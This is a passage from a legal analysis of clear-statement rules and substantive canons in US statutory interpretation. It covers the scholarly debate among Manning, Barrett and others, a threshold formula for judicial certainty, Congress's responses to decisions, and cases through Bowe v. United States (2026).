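Manning denies that the Constitution contains free-standing values for courts to promote. His *Federalism and the Generality Problem in Constitutional Interpretation* (2009) criticised the Court for inferring from many separate provisions a general purpose of protecting the states, then using that purpose to create new limits on federal power, including the rule in *Gregory*. *Federalism as a Constitutional Concept* (2017) notes that the Constitution never uses the word "federalism", though several provisions deal with the powers of the federal and state governments.

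Those provisions were compromises. The Constitution gives each state two senators and forbids Congress to form a new state out of an existing one without its consent, but it also makes valid federal law supreme over state law. A judge who draws a general value of state autonomy from these provisions and promotes it further may give the states more than the compromises did. Manning writes that once judges detach constitutional values from the provisions that define them, "they are just values". He adds that the Constitution was also meant to create a stronger national government, so a judge could use the same method to demand clear text before reading a federal law as leaving the states alone.

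In a partial reply, then-Professor Amy Coney Barrett argued in *Substantive Canons and Faithful Agency* (2010) that constitutionally inspired canons come from an identifiable, closed set of norms, so they disturb legislative bargains more predictably than a judge's general sense of fairness would. She described the canons as "stop and think" measures and accepted that they might sometimes overprotect a value, because Congress could respond. McGarity thinks the set is not closed, since judges can describe federalism or the separation of powers as broadly as they like. This objection seems right about the general balance between state and federal power in *Sackett*, but it is less convincing about state immunity or consent to spending conditions, where the interest is easier to identify.

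Another reply points to established practice. *Suspect Spheres, Not Enumerated Powers* shares much of Manning's scepticism about courts' ability to find limits beyond the text, but notes that the Court and others continue to treat some kinds of federal lawmaking as suspect. For example, the Court forbids Congress to order state governments to carry out a federal programme. If judges may infer that outright prohibition, requiring clear wording seems modest by comparison. Manning would reject this reply because he thinks the prohibition has the same defect.

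Defenders can also rely on specific clauses. The Constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws, and *Landgraf* cited several provisions that limit retroactive laws. But on Manning's reasoning, these clauses may count against the canon, because the framers chose where to forbid retroactivity and a court that resists it elsewhere may be going beyond what they agreed to. The rule in *Landgraf* can survive this objection because fair notice supports it even without the Constitution. *Gregory* depends more on a constitutional basis, unless Bellia and Clark are right that its rule is older than the Constitution.

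Eskridge and Frickey argued that if courts leave federalism to the political process because they cannot tell which state functions deserve protection, they will have the same trouble deciding which functions deserve a clear-statement rule. Defenders can answer that misreading a statute is less serious than misreading the Constitution. Whether this is true depends on how much harm each mistake does and how long it lasts.

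### How sure a court should be

Let *A* be the harm from imposing an effect that Congress did not enact, and *B* the harm from withholding one that it did. Let *p* be the probability that Congress enacted the effect.

If the court imposes the effect, it is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*A*. If it withholds the effect, the expected cost is *pB*. Imposing the effect is cheaper when (1 − *p*)*A* is less than *pB*, which means:

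*p* > *A* / (*A* + *B*)

If *A* is 9 and *B* is 1, the court should impose the effect only if it is more than 90% sure. At 80%, the expected loss is 1.8 (0.2 × 9) from imposing the effect and 0.8 (0.8 × 1) from withholding it, so the court should withhold it even though Congress probably enacted it. If *A* and *B* are both 1, the threshold is 50%, and the court follows the more probable reading.

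Under the formula, if a court refuses to find a waiver of immunity whenever a reading that preserves immunity has at least a 5% chance of being right, it is acting as if a wrongly imposed waiver were 19 times as harmful as a wrongly withheld one. That is hard to believe about the money in *Nordic Village*, where either the Treasury or the company's creditors would lose the same $20,000. Defenders of the immunity rules therefore have to rely heavily on Congress's control over public money, not on the size of the loss.

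Judges have to choose the values of *A* and *B* themselves, so a judge who cares more about states than about plaintiffs can pick ones that reflect that preference. The formula also counts only the total harm, although the same people may suffer it repeatedly. *Disability and the Ongoing Federalism Revolution* shows that cases about disability established and entrenched the federalism clear-statement rules in the 1980s and early 1990s.

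The formula also does not justify excluding evidence. *How Clear is "Clear"?*, an article in the Virginia Law Review, describes "evidence rules" that tell a court to consult the text before other sources. The threshold concerns how sure the court must be, and reliable legislative history could help the court estimate *p*. The formula considers one dispute at a time, so it leaves out the possibility that a strict rule will make Congress write future statutes more clearly.

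The threshold also depends on how long each mistake lasts. Suppose either mistake does one unit of harm a year until Congress corrects it. If Congress would take six years to remove a wrongly imposed effect but only two to restore a wrongly withheld one, *A* is 6 and *B* is 2, so the threshold is 75%. If the periods are reversed, the threshold falls to 25%, and the court should impose the effect even if there is only a 30% chance that Congress enacted it. A clear-statement rule is therefore easier to defend if Congress can quickly restore what the Court has withheld.

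### How Congress has responded

The Congressional Research Service notes that when a court uses the avoidance canon to interpret a statute, its reading governs unless Congress amends the statute, even if another reading was more natural. The same is true of other clear-statement rules. Defenders of these rules can point to at least five decisions after which Congress enacted clearer text.

| Decision | Amendment | What the new text provides |
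|---|---|---|
| *Atascadero* (June 1985) | October 1986 | States are not immune from suits under four named laws, or any other federal law against discrimination by recipients of federal money |
| *Dellmuth* (June 1989) | October 1990 | States are not immune from suits under the special-education law |
| *Arabian American Oil* (March 1991) | November 1991 | "Employee" includes a US citizen working abroad, with exceptions for conflicting foreign law and some foreign employers |
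| *Nordic Village* (February 1992) | October 1994 | The Code abrogates immunity for listed provisions and expressly allows money recoveries |
| *Morrison* (June 2010) | July 2010 | Federal courts have jurisdiction over some government fraud cases involving foreign transactions |

Congress responded in less than three years each time, so it plainly can respond. Some of the new text was also better than the old. For example, Rehnquist had worried that Title VII would govern a French company in France, and the 1991 amendment explicitly dealt with that problem. A court could not have written such detailed exceptions simply by ruling for the employee.

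But the amendments came too late to help the people who had lost. The 1986 and 1990 laws applied only to later violations, and the 1991 law did not apply to past conduct abroad. The 1994 law applied to pending bankruptcies, but Nordic Village's trustee had already lost in the Supreme Court.

The new texts did not end the arguments either. In *Sossamon*, a prisoner relied on the 1986 law's reference to "any other" law against discrimination, but the Court held that the phrase did not clearly cover the law on prisoners' religious rights. The 1994 text led to the disputes in *Lac du Flambeau* and *Miller*.

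Congress's response to *Morrison* is the most awkward example. Congress began working on the provision before the decision, when lower courts treated the foreign reach of securities law as a question of jurisdiction. The new text therefore gives courts "jurisdiction" over cases brought by the government if significant steps in the fraud occurred in the United States, or if conduct abroad had a foreseeable and substantial effect there. But *Morrison* had just held that the foreign reach of section 10(b) depends on what the section prohibits, not on courts' jurisdiction. Read literally, the amendment gives courts a power they already had and leaves the prohibition unchanged.

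In *SEC v. Scoville* (2019), the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that Congress had nevertheless made its purpose clear enough to extend the prohibition abroad in government cases. This reading is sensible because the provision would otherwise achieve almost nothing, but it relies on context and purpose to repair a mistake in the text that was supposed to supply a clear statement. Congress only ordered a study of whether to let private investors sue.

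These five examples can't show how often Congress responds, because it responded in all of them. After *Arlington*, several bills to let parents recover experts' fees failed in Congress. Congress hasn't responded to *Gregory* either, but that doesn't prove that the process doesn't work, because Congress may be content to let states set retirement ages for their own judges.

A narrow interpretation can be harder to reverse than a decision striking a statute down. *Chevron and the Substantive Canons* cites the administrative-law scholar Jerry Mashaw for this possibility. When a court strikes a law down, everyone who wanted some version of it has a reason to bargain again, but when a court narrows the law, those who prefer the narrower version can block any amendment.

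McGarity argues that when courts reject an agency's action for lack of clear authority, there is now a "vanishingly small likelihood" that Congress will specifically authorise it. He attributes this to the polarisation of the parties and the ability of a minority of senators to block a bill by threatening a filibuster. The five amendments do not refute him, since four date from 1986 to 1994 and the other was part of a major financial reform that Congress was already about to pass. But they mostly concern who may sue and where a law applies, and such amendments may be easier to pass than new powers for a disputed agency programme.

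If McGarity is right, the resistance-norm account still works for a new statute whose drafters know the rule, because they can include the necessary words before the bill passes, but it works much less well for an old one. Congress passed the Clean Water Act in 1972 without warning that it would later need exceedingly clear language to protect wetlands. To add that language now, the Act's supporters would have to win a second legislative fight over a power they reasonably thought they had secured in the first.

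## Whether the rules fit textualism and faithful agency

A clear-statement rule can make a judge reject the most natural reading of a statute in favor of one that is merely possible. If judges are faithful agents and the enacted text is the law, they need authority to do that, and a good reason for demanding explicit text does not by itself give it to them.

*West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) shows how clear-statement rules can conflict with textualism. Congress had told the Environmental Protection Agency to base power plants' emission limits on the "best system of emission reduction", and the agency chose a system that included replacing coal power with cleaner energy. The majority conceded that "system" could cover this, but required clearer authorisation under the major questions doctrine because the agency was claiming unprecedented power over the electricity industry. Justice Elena Kagan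 objected in dissent that when textualism would frustrate the Court's goals, special canons "magically appear as get-out-of-text-free cards".

In *A Matter of Interpretation* (1997), Justice Antonin Scalia called substantive canons "dice-loading rules" that cause "a lot of trouble" for "the honest textualist", and he doubted that courts had the authority to impose them. He applied many of them anyway, including in his opinion for the Court in *Nordic Village*. He tentatively suggested that some of the rules only exaggerate what ordinary interpretation would produce. For example, ending a state's immunity is so extraordinary that one would expect Congress to do it explicitly.

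Barrett pointed out in 2010 that purposivists have a similar problem. A clear-statement rule can also defeat Congress's purpose, as it did in *Arlington*. The rules pose no difficulty for judges who see themselves as Congress's partners, entitled to adjust statutes to fit public values, but few federal judges describe their job that way.

### Barrett's appeal to the Constitution

Barrett first read every federal decision from 1789 to 1840 in which a court applied a canon of any kind. English judges had claimed a power to rewrite statutes in the name of fairness. Early federal judges largely gave up that power, but they kept using canons to favour less natural readings.

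English judges could be bold in narrowing statutes. When Parliament made it a capital crime to steal "sheep, or other cattle", the judges thought "other cattle" was too vague to justify a death sentence, so they applied the law only to sheep. Parliament then had to pass another statute that named bulls, cows, oxen and several other animals. Barrett did not think this history settled the question for American courts, because the early American cases were few and the judges often did not make clear whether they were estimating what Congress wanted.

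Her main argument relied on judicial review. A judge who strikes down a statute obeys the Constitution instead of Congress. Barrett suggested that this power might include a smaller one, to push a statute's words towards a constitutional value without contradicting them. She set three limits:

- The reading the judge adopts must be plausible, because no canon can overcome plain text.
- The value must be a reasonably specific constitutional one. State sovereignty qualifies, but fairness in general does not.
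- The canon must actually advance that value.

Under this theory, a canon that protects any other value can only break ties between equally plausible readings. Barrett gave the presumption against retroactivity as an example of a canon without a constitutional basis. If she was right, that presumption would be much weaker than the rule in *Landgraf*. Her support for the rule on state immunity was also conditional. The rule made more sense to her if the Constitution lets Congress remove that immunity only in narrow circumstances than if Congress has a broad power to do so.

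She admitted that the argument was not "rock solid". She wrote that it would be reasonable, and perhaps more formally satisfying, to conclude that these canons exceed the judicial power. She was reluctant to do so partly because courts had used them for so long.

Eidelson and Stephenson reject the constitutional defence of clear-statement canons. A textualist could enforce a constitutional requirement that Congress use explicit words for some purpose, but would first have to find that requirement in the Constitution. A looser version of the defence holds that judges may promote constitutional values beyond what the Constitution requires. Textualists condemn the same reasoning when judges apply it to a statute, as the Court did in *Holy Trinity*.

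Scalia had made a related objection in his dissent in *Dickerson v. United States* (2000), a case about the warnings police must give suspects before questioning them. He denied that the Court could impose "prophylactic" restrictions that go further than the Constitution does. Barrett answered that a canon, unlike a constitutional ruling, leaves Congress free to write a clearer law. That difference makes the canons less harmful, but it does not explain where judges get the power to use them. The constitutional defence is more convincing for a judge who already accepts that courts may build protective rules around the Constitution, and most textualists say they do not accept this.

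### The babysitter and the credit card

After joining the Court, Barrett offered a different defence for the major questions doctrine. In *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023), she imagined a parent who hands a babysitter a credit card and says, "Make sure the kids have fun." The sitter takes the children to an out-of-town amusement park and pays for a night in a hotel. The trip fits the literal words, but Barrett thought that a reasonable person would not understand them to allow it, because a parent willing to approve such a large trip would normally say so more clearly.

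On this account, the doctrine helps a court find the most natural reading and does not override it. Barrett added that other facts could change the answer, such as park tickets left on the counter or similar trips the sitter had taken the children on before. A rule imposed from outside would work differently. Suppose a local law barred sitters from taking children away overnight unless the parent expressly mentioned an overnight trip. The table shows whether the sitter may take the trip under Barrett's approach and under that law.

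| What the sitter knows | Reading the instruction in context | Applying the outside rule |
|---|---|---|
| Only the instruction | Probably not | No |
| The parent left park tickets on the counter | Yes | No |
| The sitter has often taken the children on such trips | Probably | No |
| The parent added "including a night away" | Yes | Yes |

The tickets on the counter show that the parent approved the trip, but the outside rule still forbids it. A clear-statement rule works the same way when it makes a court disregard good evidence of what Congress meant. Defending a canon as part of a statute's context therefore works only if the canon gives way to such evidence.

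*The Incompatibility of Substantive Canons and Textualism* argues that even this modest defence proves little. A lawmaker's failure to mention an effect specifically is good evidence against it only if a lawmaker who wanted the effect would have felt a need to mention it. There is no such need when the ordinary meaning of the words clearly covers the effect. A parent who says "take them anywhere you like, for as long as you like" has no reason to add "including amusement parks". Silence is therefore only weak evidence against an effect, and it is weakest for the broad, clear language that these canons most often restrict.

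Brian Slocum and Kevin Tobia replied in *The Linguistic and Substantive Canons* (2023) that the usual division between linguistic and substantive canons is too sharp. Readers often supply unstated limits to general words, and some canons that lawyers call substantive may reflect those limits. If a school announces that "no student may use a phone", pupils will assume the rule covers phone use at school from now on, not a call they made at home last year. This supports the presumptions against applying statutes to foreign and past conduct, at least as guides to meaning. It gives less support to the rules on waivers of immunity, since nothing in ordinary speech suggests that "any person" excludes a government when the statute has just defined "person" to include one.

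MacPhee's student note, *The Textualist Basis for Substantive Canons* (2026), defends some of the canons more fully. He argues that semantic canons also depend on assumptions from outside the text, some of them unrealistic. For instance, judges presume that a word keeps the same meaning throughout a statute, although drafters are often not that careful. Textualists also correct obvious misprints. If a law made "the winning party" pay the other side's legal fees, a reasonable reader would see that Congress meant the losing party. MacPhee concludes that judges may, and indeed must, consider a substantive value if a reasonable reader would.

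He then accuses Eidelson and Stephenson of treating Congress as a person with thoughts and habits, when a textualist should ask only what readers would understand. This reply is not very convincing, because readers who draw a conclusion from what a speaker left out must have some idea of why the speaker left it out. Barrett's example depends on the idea that a parent who approved the trip would have been clearer.

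MacPhee makes a better argument about federalism, comparing the state and federal governments to two parents with equal authority over their children. If the mother says, "Everyone has to spend an hour practicing piano before dinner", nobody thinks she is ordering the father to practice. But if she says everyone must pack before the family leaves for Hawaii, her words probably include him.

The first command supports a presumption like the one in *Gregory*, because general words can have an unstated limit when the speaker normally has no authority over an equal. In the second, context overcomes that presumption by making it plain that the mother meant to include the father, although she did not name him. MacPhee accepts this limit and does not defend inflexible clear-statement rules. He thinks most substantive canons would probably fail his test. If he is right, courts may keep a federalism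 canon, but they should weigh it alongside other evidence of meaning rather than require unmistakable text.

Whether readers bring these expectations to a text is partly a question of fact. In *Major Questions, Common Sense?* (2024), Tobia, Daniel Walters and Slocum described Barrett's babysitter example to ordinary Americans and asked whether the trip broke the parent's instruction. A large majority said it did not.

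The result counts against Barrett's argument, since she had offered the example as common sense. It is not decisive, because people may think that the sitter obeyed the instruction but used poor judgement, and they may expect Congress to be more explicit than a parent. But a defender who relies on those differences can no longer rely on the babysitter example, and needs separate evidence about how people read statutes. The survey also does not test MacPhee's example about the two parents, because it did not cover instructions to an equal.

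### Canons as background law

A canon that doesn't match ordinary speech could still be part of what lawyers know. If courts have long refused to apply general words in a certain way, Congress can write with that practice in mind, and a reader who knows the law will read the statute accordingly. Scalia is the textualist most closely associated with this defence.

In her 2010 article, Barrett asked how such a convention could begin. The first judges to apply a canon had no settled practice to rely on. If they had the power to invent it, it is unclear why later judges cannot invent others. If they lacked that power, later judges need a reason to keep applying the canon. One possible reason is that Congress relied on it when writing older statutes, but that would justify keeping the canon only for those statutes, not new ones.

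The Supreme Court has done something similar with suits by private plaintiffs. In *Cannon v. University of Chicago* (1979), it interpreted a 1972 law using the generous approach to such suits that courts took in 1972, although it had since adopted a stricter general approach. Applied to clear-statement rules, this method would protect Congress from changes it could not foresee. For example, it would count against the result in *Dellmuth*, where the statute was older than the test.

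Eidelson and Stephenson ask whether judges can "bootstrap" substantive canons into the meaning of statutes by using them often enough. They conclude that textualists cannot justify anything like current practice in this way without accepting positions they normally reject. For example, judges for much of the twentieth century routinely consulted committee reports, a form of legislative history, and Congress could expect them to do so. If judicial habits become part of a statute's meaning, textualists should give those reports weight when they read statutes from that period, which few of them are willing to do.

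William Baude and Stephen Sachs had already offered a way around the problem in *The Law of Interpretation* (2017), which argues that rules for reading legal texts can themselves be law. Contract law, for instance, has rules about what an agreement does when it is silent on some point, and a judge can apply them without pretending that the parties had thought about it. Similarly, a statute's legal effect may depend on both its words and unwritten rules that were already in force. A judge who applies such a rule is following the law rather than improving it, and Congress can change the rule by statute.

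This seems a better answer to Scalia's question about authority than any claim about ordinary English, because it does not require ordinary readers to have heard of the canon. But it gives up the idea that the enacted text alone is the law, and it requires proof that the rule was law when Congress acted. That proof is fairly easy to find for a very old rule, such as the strict reading of criminal statutes, and much harder to find for a test that the Court has recently made stricter.

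Bellia and Clark try to trace the federalism canons to rules older than the Constitution. If they succeed, a skilled reader of federal statutes would have known the canons from the start, and applying them would be ordinary interpretation. Barrett's research partly supports their argument. It shows that the principle that general words do not bind the sovereign is ancient, but that courts did not apply it to waivers and abrogations of immunity until the twentieth century. MacPhee attributes the early lack of cases on state immunity to the fact that Congress and litigants had apparently not tried to get around it before the 1840s. That is plausible, but there are still no early decisions showing how clear a statute had to be.

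Age also cannot justify a canon that contradicts the text. In *United States v. Herron* (1873), the Supreme Court held that a bankrupt still owed money to the federal government, although the statute released him from "all debts". Barrett thought courts had no more right to make that exception than to exempt the rector in *Holy Trinity*. Her objection applies to a court that adds a limit to words it admits are clear, as one defence of *Bond* would allow, but not to a court that only chooses between plausible readings, which is all the Court claimed to do in *Gregory*.

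### How often a text is really ambiguous

Textualists sometimes defend substantive canons by saying they use them only when a text is ambiguous. Barrett saw no conflict with faithful agency when the possible readings of an ambiguous text were equally plausible. She reasoned that Congress had in effect left the choice to the court, which could use any sensible policy to make it.

Textualists, however, rarely find a true tie. Eidelson and Stephenson cite *Limtiaco v. Camacho* (2007). Federal law limited Guam's debt to 10% of the "aggregate tax valuation" of its property, which could mean either the property's market value or its assessed value, as determined by local tax law. The phrase had no established definition, and the dissenters called the text a coin toss. They argued that a limit based on assessed value would serve the law's purpose badly, since Guam could change that value. The majority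 chose assessed value anyway because it thought that reading was the most natural.

If a judge can find a best reading in *Limtiaco*, a canon that applies only to ties will rarely apply. Some statutes do leave a real choice. The Patent Act, for instance, makes it unlawful to supply "a substantial portion" of an invention's parts for assembly abroad, and close reading cannot turn that phrase into a percentage. Congress plainly left some judgement to the courts, and a judge could use a canon in exercising it. But clear-statement rules matter most when a judge thinks one reading is better, as a judge easily could in *FAA v. Cooper*.

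Eidelson and Stephenson conclude that textualists must either give up most of these canons or admit that their method is less strict than they claim. Textualists who choose the second option accept that judges may depart from a statute's best reading to serve one value, so they will find it harder to criticise purposivists for departing from it to serve another.

### Gorsuch, Barrett and Kagan on the president's tariffs

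The justices argued about this directly in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, decided in February 2026. President Trump had declared national emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits, and imposed tariffs under a 1977 law that lets the president "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property in an emergency. The Supreme Court held 6–3 that the law did not authorise tariffs. Only Chief Justice John Roberts and Justices Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett relied on the major questions doctrine, so that part of Roberts's opinion lacked a majority.

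Gorsuch defended the major questions doctrine as a clear-statement rule that protects constitutional structure. In *West Virginia v. EPA*, he had quoted Barrett's 2010 phrase about judges acting as "faithful agents of the Constitution". Eidelson and Stephenson observe that he adopted her theory without her doubts about it.

Barrett was more cautious about her own theory than Gorsuch was. She was willing to tolerate the strong-form canons the Court already used but was wary of creating new ones. In *Biden v. Nebraska*, she wrote that she would not accept the major questions doctrine if it were a new strong-form canon. In 2026, she still defended the doctrine as a way of reading statutes in context.

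By the standard in Barrett's 2010 article, Gorsuch's theory fits the tariff case better than it fits *West Virginia v. EPA*. She thought then that the separation of powers was probably too general a value to justify departing from the most natural reading, but that a particular allocation of power might be specific enough. The Constitution expressly gives Congress the power to impose "Duties", so a rule that protects Congress's control over tariffs has a fairly specific basis. In *West Virginia*, the Court was protecting Congress's lawmaking power in general, and a rule covering every question of great economic or political importance has no such basis.

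Kagan, joined by Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson, thought the ordinary tools of interpretation were enough to decide the case. She objected to a doctrine that could make a court reject the best reading of a statute. In *Sackett*, however, she had accepted that a court may occasionally use a clear-statement rule to deal with vague or ambiguous text.

The case did not test their disagreement, because all six justices joined the part of Roberts's opinion that found no tariff power in the text. "Regulate" does not ordinarily mean "tax", and the government could not name another statute in which it did. Roberts also reasoned there that Congress would have granted such a power expressly, as it had consistently done in other tariff laws. Kagan could accept even this expectation of explicit text because it came from how Congress writes tariff laws, not from a value outside the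 statute.

The three approaches would produce different results if the best reading of a law gave the president a major power and a weaker but plausible reading did not. Gorsuch could adopt the weaker reading to protect Congress's authority, while Kagan would adopt the best reading and uphold the power. Barrett would first ask whether the size of the power made that reading less natural than it had seemed. If not, she would also have to uphold the power, unless one of the older canons applied.

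## How consistently courts apply the rules

Judges who accept clear-statement rules can still apply them unevenly. Critics say that courts invoke a canon in one suitable case and ignore it in the next, demand more clarity from some statutes than from others, and decide for themselves which values deserve a rule.

### How often the justices rely on canons

In *Reconsidering Substantive Canons* (2017), Krishnakumar tested scholars' long-held assumptions that substantive canons decide many cases and that textualists use them in place of legislative history. She examined the Supreme Court's decisions from January 31, 2006, when Justice Alito joined the Court, to the end of the term that began in October 2011. Her sample of 296 cases and 603 opinions included every case with a substantial discussion of a statute's meaning, except those about the federal rules of procedure and evidence.

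For each opinion, she recorded which interpretive tools the author relied on. She counted a canon even if it only supported a conclusion reached in other ways, but not if the author mentioned it only to reject it. The table shows how often several of the tools appeared.

| Tool | Share of the 603 opinions |
|---|---|
| Supreme Court precedent | 52.6% |
| Text or plain meaning | 44.8% |
| Practical consequences | 33.7% |
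| Legislative history | 25.0% |
| Substantive canons | 14.4% |
| Common law | 11.4% |

Of the 87 opinions that used a substantive canon, only 25 relied mainly on it, which is about 4% of all the opinions studied. Scalia used one in 11% of the opinions he wrote and Thomas in 12%, compared with 25% for Stevens, who was not a textualist. Four of the five conservative justices wrote or joined roughly equal numbers of opinions using canons to reach liberal and conservative results. The liberal justices used them mostly to reach liberal results.

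These figures are good evidence against the claim that canons decide a large share of statutory cases. They are much weaker evidence about whether the justices apply canons evenly, because Krishnakumar counted the times canons were used but not the times they were overlooked. If every justice overlooked a canon that should have applied, her data would not distinguish that case from one in which no canon was relevant. She also counted weaker canons such as lenity together with clear-statement rules. Federalism clear-statement rules appeared in only six opinions, and the rule on waivers of federal immunity in four.

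Mentions of clear-statement rules rose later, in the 2022–23 term, but this rise is hard to compare with her results because the Congressional Research Service searched for express references, and many it found were brief and uncontested.

### Suitable cases without a canon

A critic has to compare individual cases to show that a court ignored a canon. Eskridge and Frickey did this to support their claim that the Court of the 1980s favoured states over individual rights. Their most striking example is *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991). A federal department had forbidden doctors in a federally funded family-planning programme to advise patients about abortion. The statute was open-ended, and the ban was recent and raised questions about free speech and abortion rights. The Court upheld the ban anyway, by five to four.

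Justice O'Connor dissented in *Rust* because she thought the Court should interpret the statute narrowly and make Congress address the constitutional question explicitly. Four weeks later she wrote the opinion in *Gregory*, which protected Missouri's control over its judges by requiring unmistakable text from Congress. Rehnquist, Scalia, Kennedy and Souter were in the majority in both cases. Rehnquist wrote in *Rust* that the constitutional objections were not serious enough to trigger avoidance, since the government may choose what it funds. That could distinguish the cases, but *Gregory* did not require anyone to show that applying the age discrimination law to judges would probably be unconstitutional.

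The contrast between individual rights and state interests had exceptions. In *Burns v. United States*, decided the same month as *Gregory*, the Court relied on due process concerns to give defendants notice before a judge imposed an unexpectedly long sentence. The Court had also used canons selectively in earlier years. In *Washington v. Yakima Indian Nation* (1979), it let a state assume a patchwork of partial authority over a reservation under a federal statute. As Eskridge and Frickey note, Justice Marshall objected that the majority had not considered the presumption against state regulation of tribes, which the Court had used three years earlier to defeat the tax on a mobile home in *Bryan*. Because *Yakima* and *Bryan* involved the same canon and a similar intrusion on tribal independence, *Yakima* is stronger evidence of inconsistency than *Rust*.

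*Gonzales v. Raich* (2005) is a harder case. California let patients use marijuana on a doctor's advice. County officers accepted that Diane Monson's use complied with state law, but federal agents destroyed her six plants. She and another patient, Angel Raich, argued that Congress could not forbid them to grow marijuana at home for their own treatment. The Court held, by six votes to three, that Congress could regulate local cultivation as part of its control of the national drug market. It did not ask whether Congress had clearly chosen to override a state's policy on medical care.

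Seven months later, in *Gonzales v. Oregon* (2006), the Court held that the same drug law did not let the attorney general stop doctors from prescribing lethal drugs under Oregon's assisted-suicide law. Justice Kennedy wrote that the Court did not need a clear-statement rule to reach this result, but he relied partly on the states' traditional role in regulating medicine. Thomas, who had dissented in *Raich*, found it "perplexing" that the majority now gave weight to federalism principles it had just rejected.

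The statutory text explains much of the difference between *Raich* and *Oregon*. The Controlled Substances Act bans growing marijuana with very few exceptions, and its findings expressly mention local possession and traffic within a single state, so it would probably have satisfied a clear-statement rule if the Court had applied one in *Raich*. In *Oregon*, the attorney general relied on much vaguer language about legitimate medical practice.

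*Raich* is harder to reconcile with *Bond*. The law in *Bond* also defined its subject, chemical weapons, broadly and explicitly, yet the Court required a further indication that Congress meant to reach local crime. Federal law arguably intruded more in *Raich*, because California had chosen to permit what the patients were doing, whereas Pennsylvania already made assault a crime. The best distinction is that the drug law included congressional findings, while the chemical weapons law had nothing comparable about local poisonings.

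### Deadlines and a court's power to hear a case

The Court has also varied how much clarity it requires. In *Zadvydas*, it found an unwritten time limit on detention, but in *Jennings* it refused to add one without a basis in the text. A broad definition was enough in *Yeskey* but not in *Bond*.

The Court has been more consistent about procedural limits such as filing deadlines. If a deadline is jurisdictional, a court has no power to hear a late case, however good the excuse and even if the other side never objected. Because this result is harsh, courts treat a procedural limit as jurisdictional only if Congress clearly says so.

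In *Boechler v. Commissioner* (2022), a law firm petitioned the Tax Court one day after a 30-day deadline. The statute gave the Tax Court jurisdiction over "such matter", which could refer either to petitions filed on time or to this type of dispute generally. Barrett, writing for a unanimous Court, held that it was plausible but not clear that the deadline was jurisdictional, so the firm could still ask for it to be excused.

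In *Harrow v. Department of Defense* (2024), a civilian employee challenged a six-day unpaid furlough. The board that hears such disputes took more than five years to decide, and he missed the 60-day deadline to appeal because he did not learn of its decision in time. The Court again held unanimously that the deadline was not jurisdictional. The statute set the deadline but did not clearly deprive the appeals court of the power to hear a late appeal.

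In *The Supreme Court Applies an Uncontroversial Clear Statement Rule*, Nachmany, who had worked on a brief supporting Harrow, took this unanimity as a sign that not every clear-statement rule troubles textualists. But he also reported that Gorsuch called the rule "a little awkward" at oral argument and asked both sides to justify it. Harrow's lawyer replied that courts had used the word "jurisdiction" loosely, with consequences Congress probably never intended, and that Congress now writes deadlines knowing how courts will read them. The government traced the rule to a 2006 decision, so Congress's knowledge of the rule cannot justify applying it to older statutes.

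### Bowe and the Court's own power of review

In *Bowe v. United States* (2026), the Court required similar clarity before giving up its power to review a case. Michael Bowe pleaded guilty in 2008 to attempted robbery, conspiracy and using a gun in a "crime of violence". The gun conviction accounted for 10 of his 24 years in prison. Later decisions made it likely that neither of his other offences counted as a crime of violence. He had already challenged his conviction once, so a 1996 law required him to get permission from a panel of appeals judges before trying again. The panel refused because he had raised the same claim before.

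The appeals courts disagreed about whether the ban on repeated claims covered federal prisoners, but the Supreme Court first had to decide whether it could hear the case. The section on state prisoners, section 2244, bars anyone from challenging a panel's decision by "a petition for rehearing or for a writ of certiorari", the usual way to seek Supreme Court review. The section on federal prisoners does not mention certiorari, but it requires a second motion to be "certified as provided in section 2244 by a panel" of appeals judges. The Court had to decide whether this cross-reference also applied the bar on Supreme Court review to federal prisoners.

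Justice Sotomayor, writing for five justices, held that it did not. Congress has given the Court broad power to review cases from the courts of appeals and must speak clearly to make an exception. It need not use particular words, but a provision is not clear enough if it can reasonably be read in more than one way. She read the cross-reference as covering only how a panel decides whether to certify a motion, whereas the certiorari bar concerns what a prisoner may do afterwards in another court. She therefore found the text "at most ambiguous". She also held that the ban on repeated claims applies only to state prisoners.

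Sotomayor took the rule from *Castro v. United States* (2003), in which the Court declined to bar a class of prisoners from seeking its review "without any clear indication" that Congress wanted this. She cited *Boechler* and *Morrison* to show that courts sometimes require clarity even when Congress plainly has the constitutional power to act.

Gorsuch, joined by Thomas, Alito and Barrett, replied that the rule came from "thin air". He thought the cross-reference incorporated the whole procedure, including the finality of the panel's decision. Every appeals court to consider whether federal prisoners could seek rehearing had held that they could not. The same sentence of the statute bars both rehearing and certiorari, and the majority did not disturb the rehearing rulings. In his view, the majority had removed the words "or for a writ of certiorari" for federal prisoners and kept them for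 state prisoners.

Gorsuch also found no legal basis for the rule. Constitutional avoidance could not support it, because the Court had upheld the law's limits on repeated challenges in 1996. *Boechler* was about whether a limit is jurisdictional, which nobody disputed in *Bowe*. *Castro* had rejected an interpretation that let the government but not the prisoner seek review, whereas this bar applied equally to both. Gorsuch added that the Court could instead have settled the disagreement by inviting an appeals court to send it the legal question directly.

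Foster, in *The Supreme Court Creates a New Clear-Statement Rule*, considers the presumption against implied repeals the majority's most persuasive support. Under that presumption, courts are reluctant to conclude that a later law silently removed part of a power granted by an earlier one. Gorsuch answered that the bar on certiorari was express, but it is express only for state prisoners and reaches federal prisoners only through the cross-reference. The majority therefore had good reason to be cautious, though that caution may not have required a new rule. Foster points out that Sotomayor could probably have argued that her reading of the statute was the most natural one, and that she never said whether it was.

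The Court did not obviously require more clarity in *Bowe* than in recent immunity cases. In *Kirtz*, it relied on a separate definition that applied in full wherever the word "person" appeared, while the cross-reference in *Bowe* was limited to certification "by a panel". The complaint about which values courts protect with clear-statement rules is stronger here, because the Court's rule in *Bowe* protects one of its own powers.

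### Whether different triggers explain the results

Defenders of these rules can answer that each has its own trigger, so courts may treat two statutes differently without being inconsistent. This answer works well when the trigger is easy to identify, such as a claim for money from the United States or a law that increases liability for past conduct.

The answer is less convincing when the Court chooses a rule's trigger as it decides the case. In its 2022–23 term, the Court declined to create two new clear-statement rules for particular federal criminal laws, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Court said such rules are appropriate for "historically or constitutionally grounded norms that we would not expect Congress to unsettle lightly". This test excludes some proposals, but judges still have to decide which norms qualify and which changes would be surprising.

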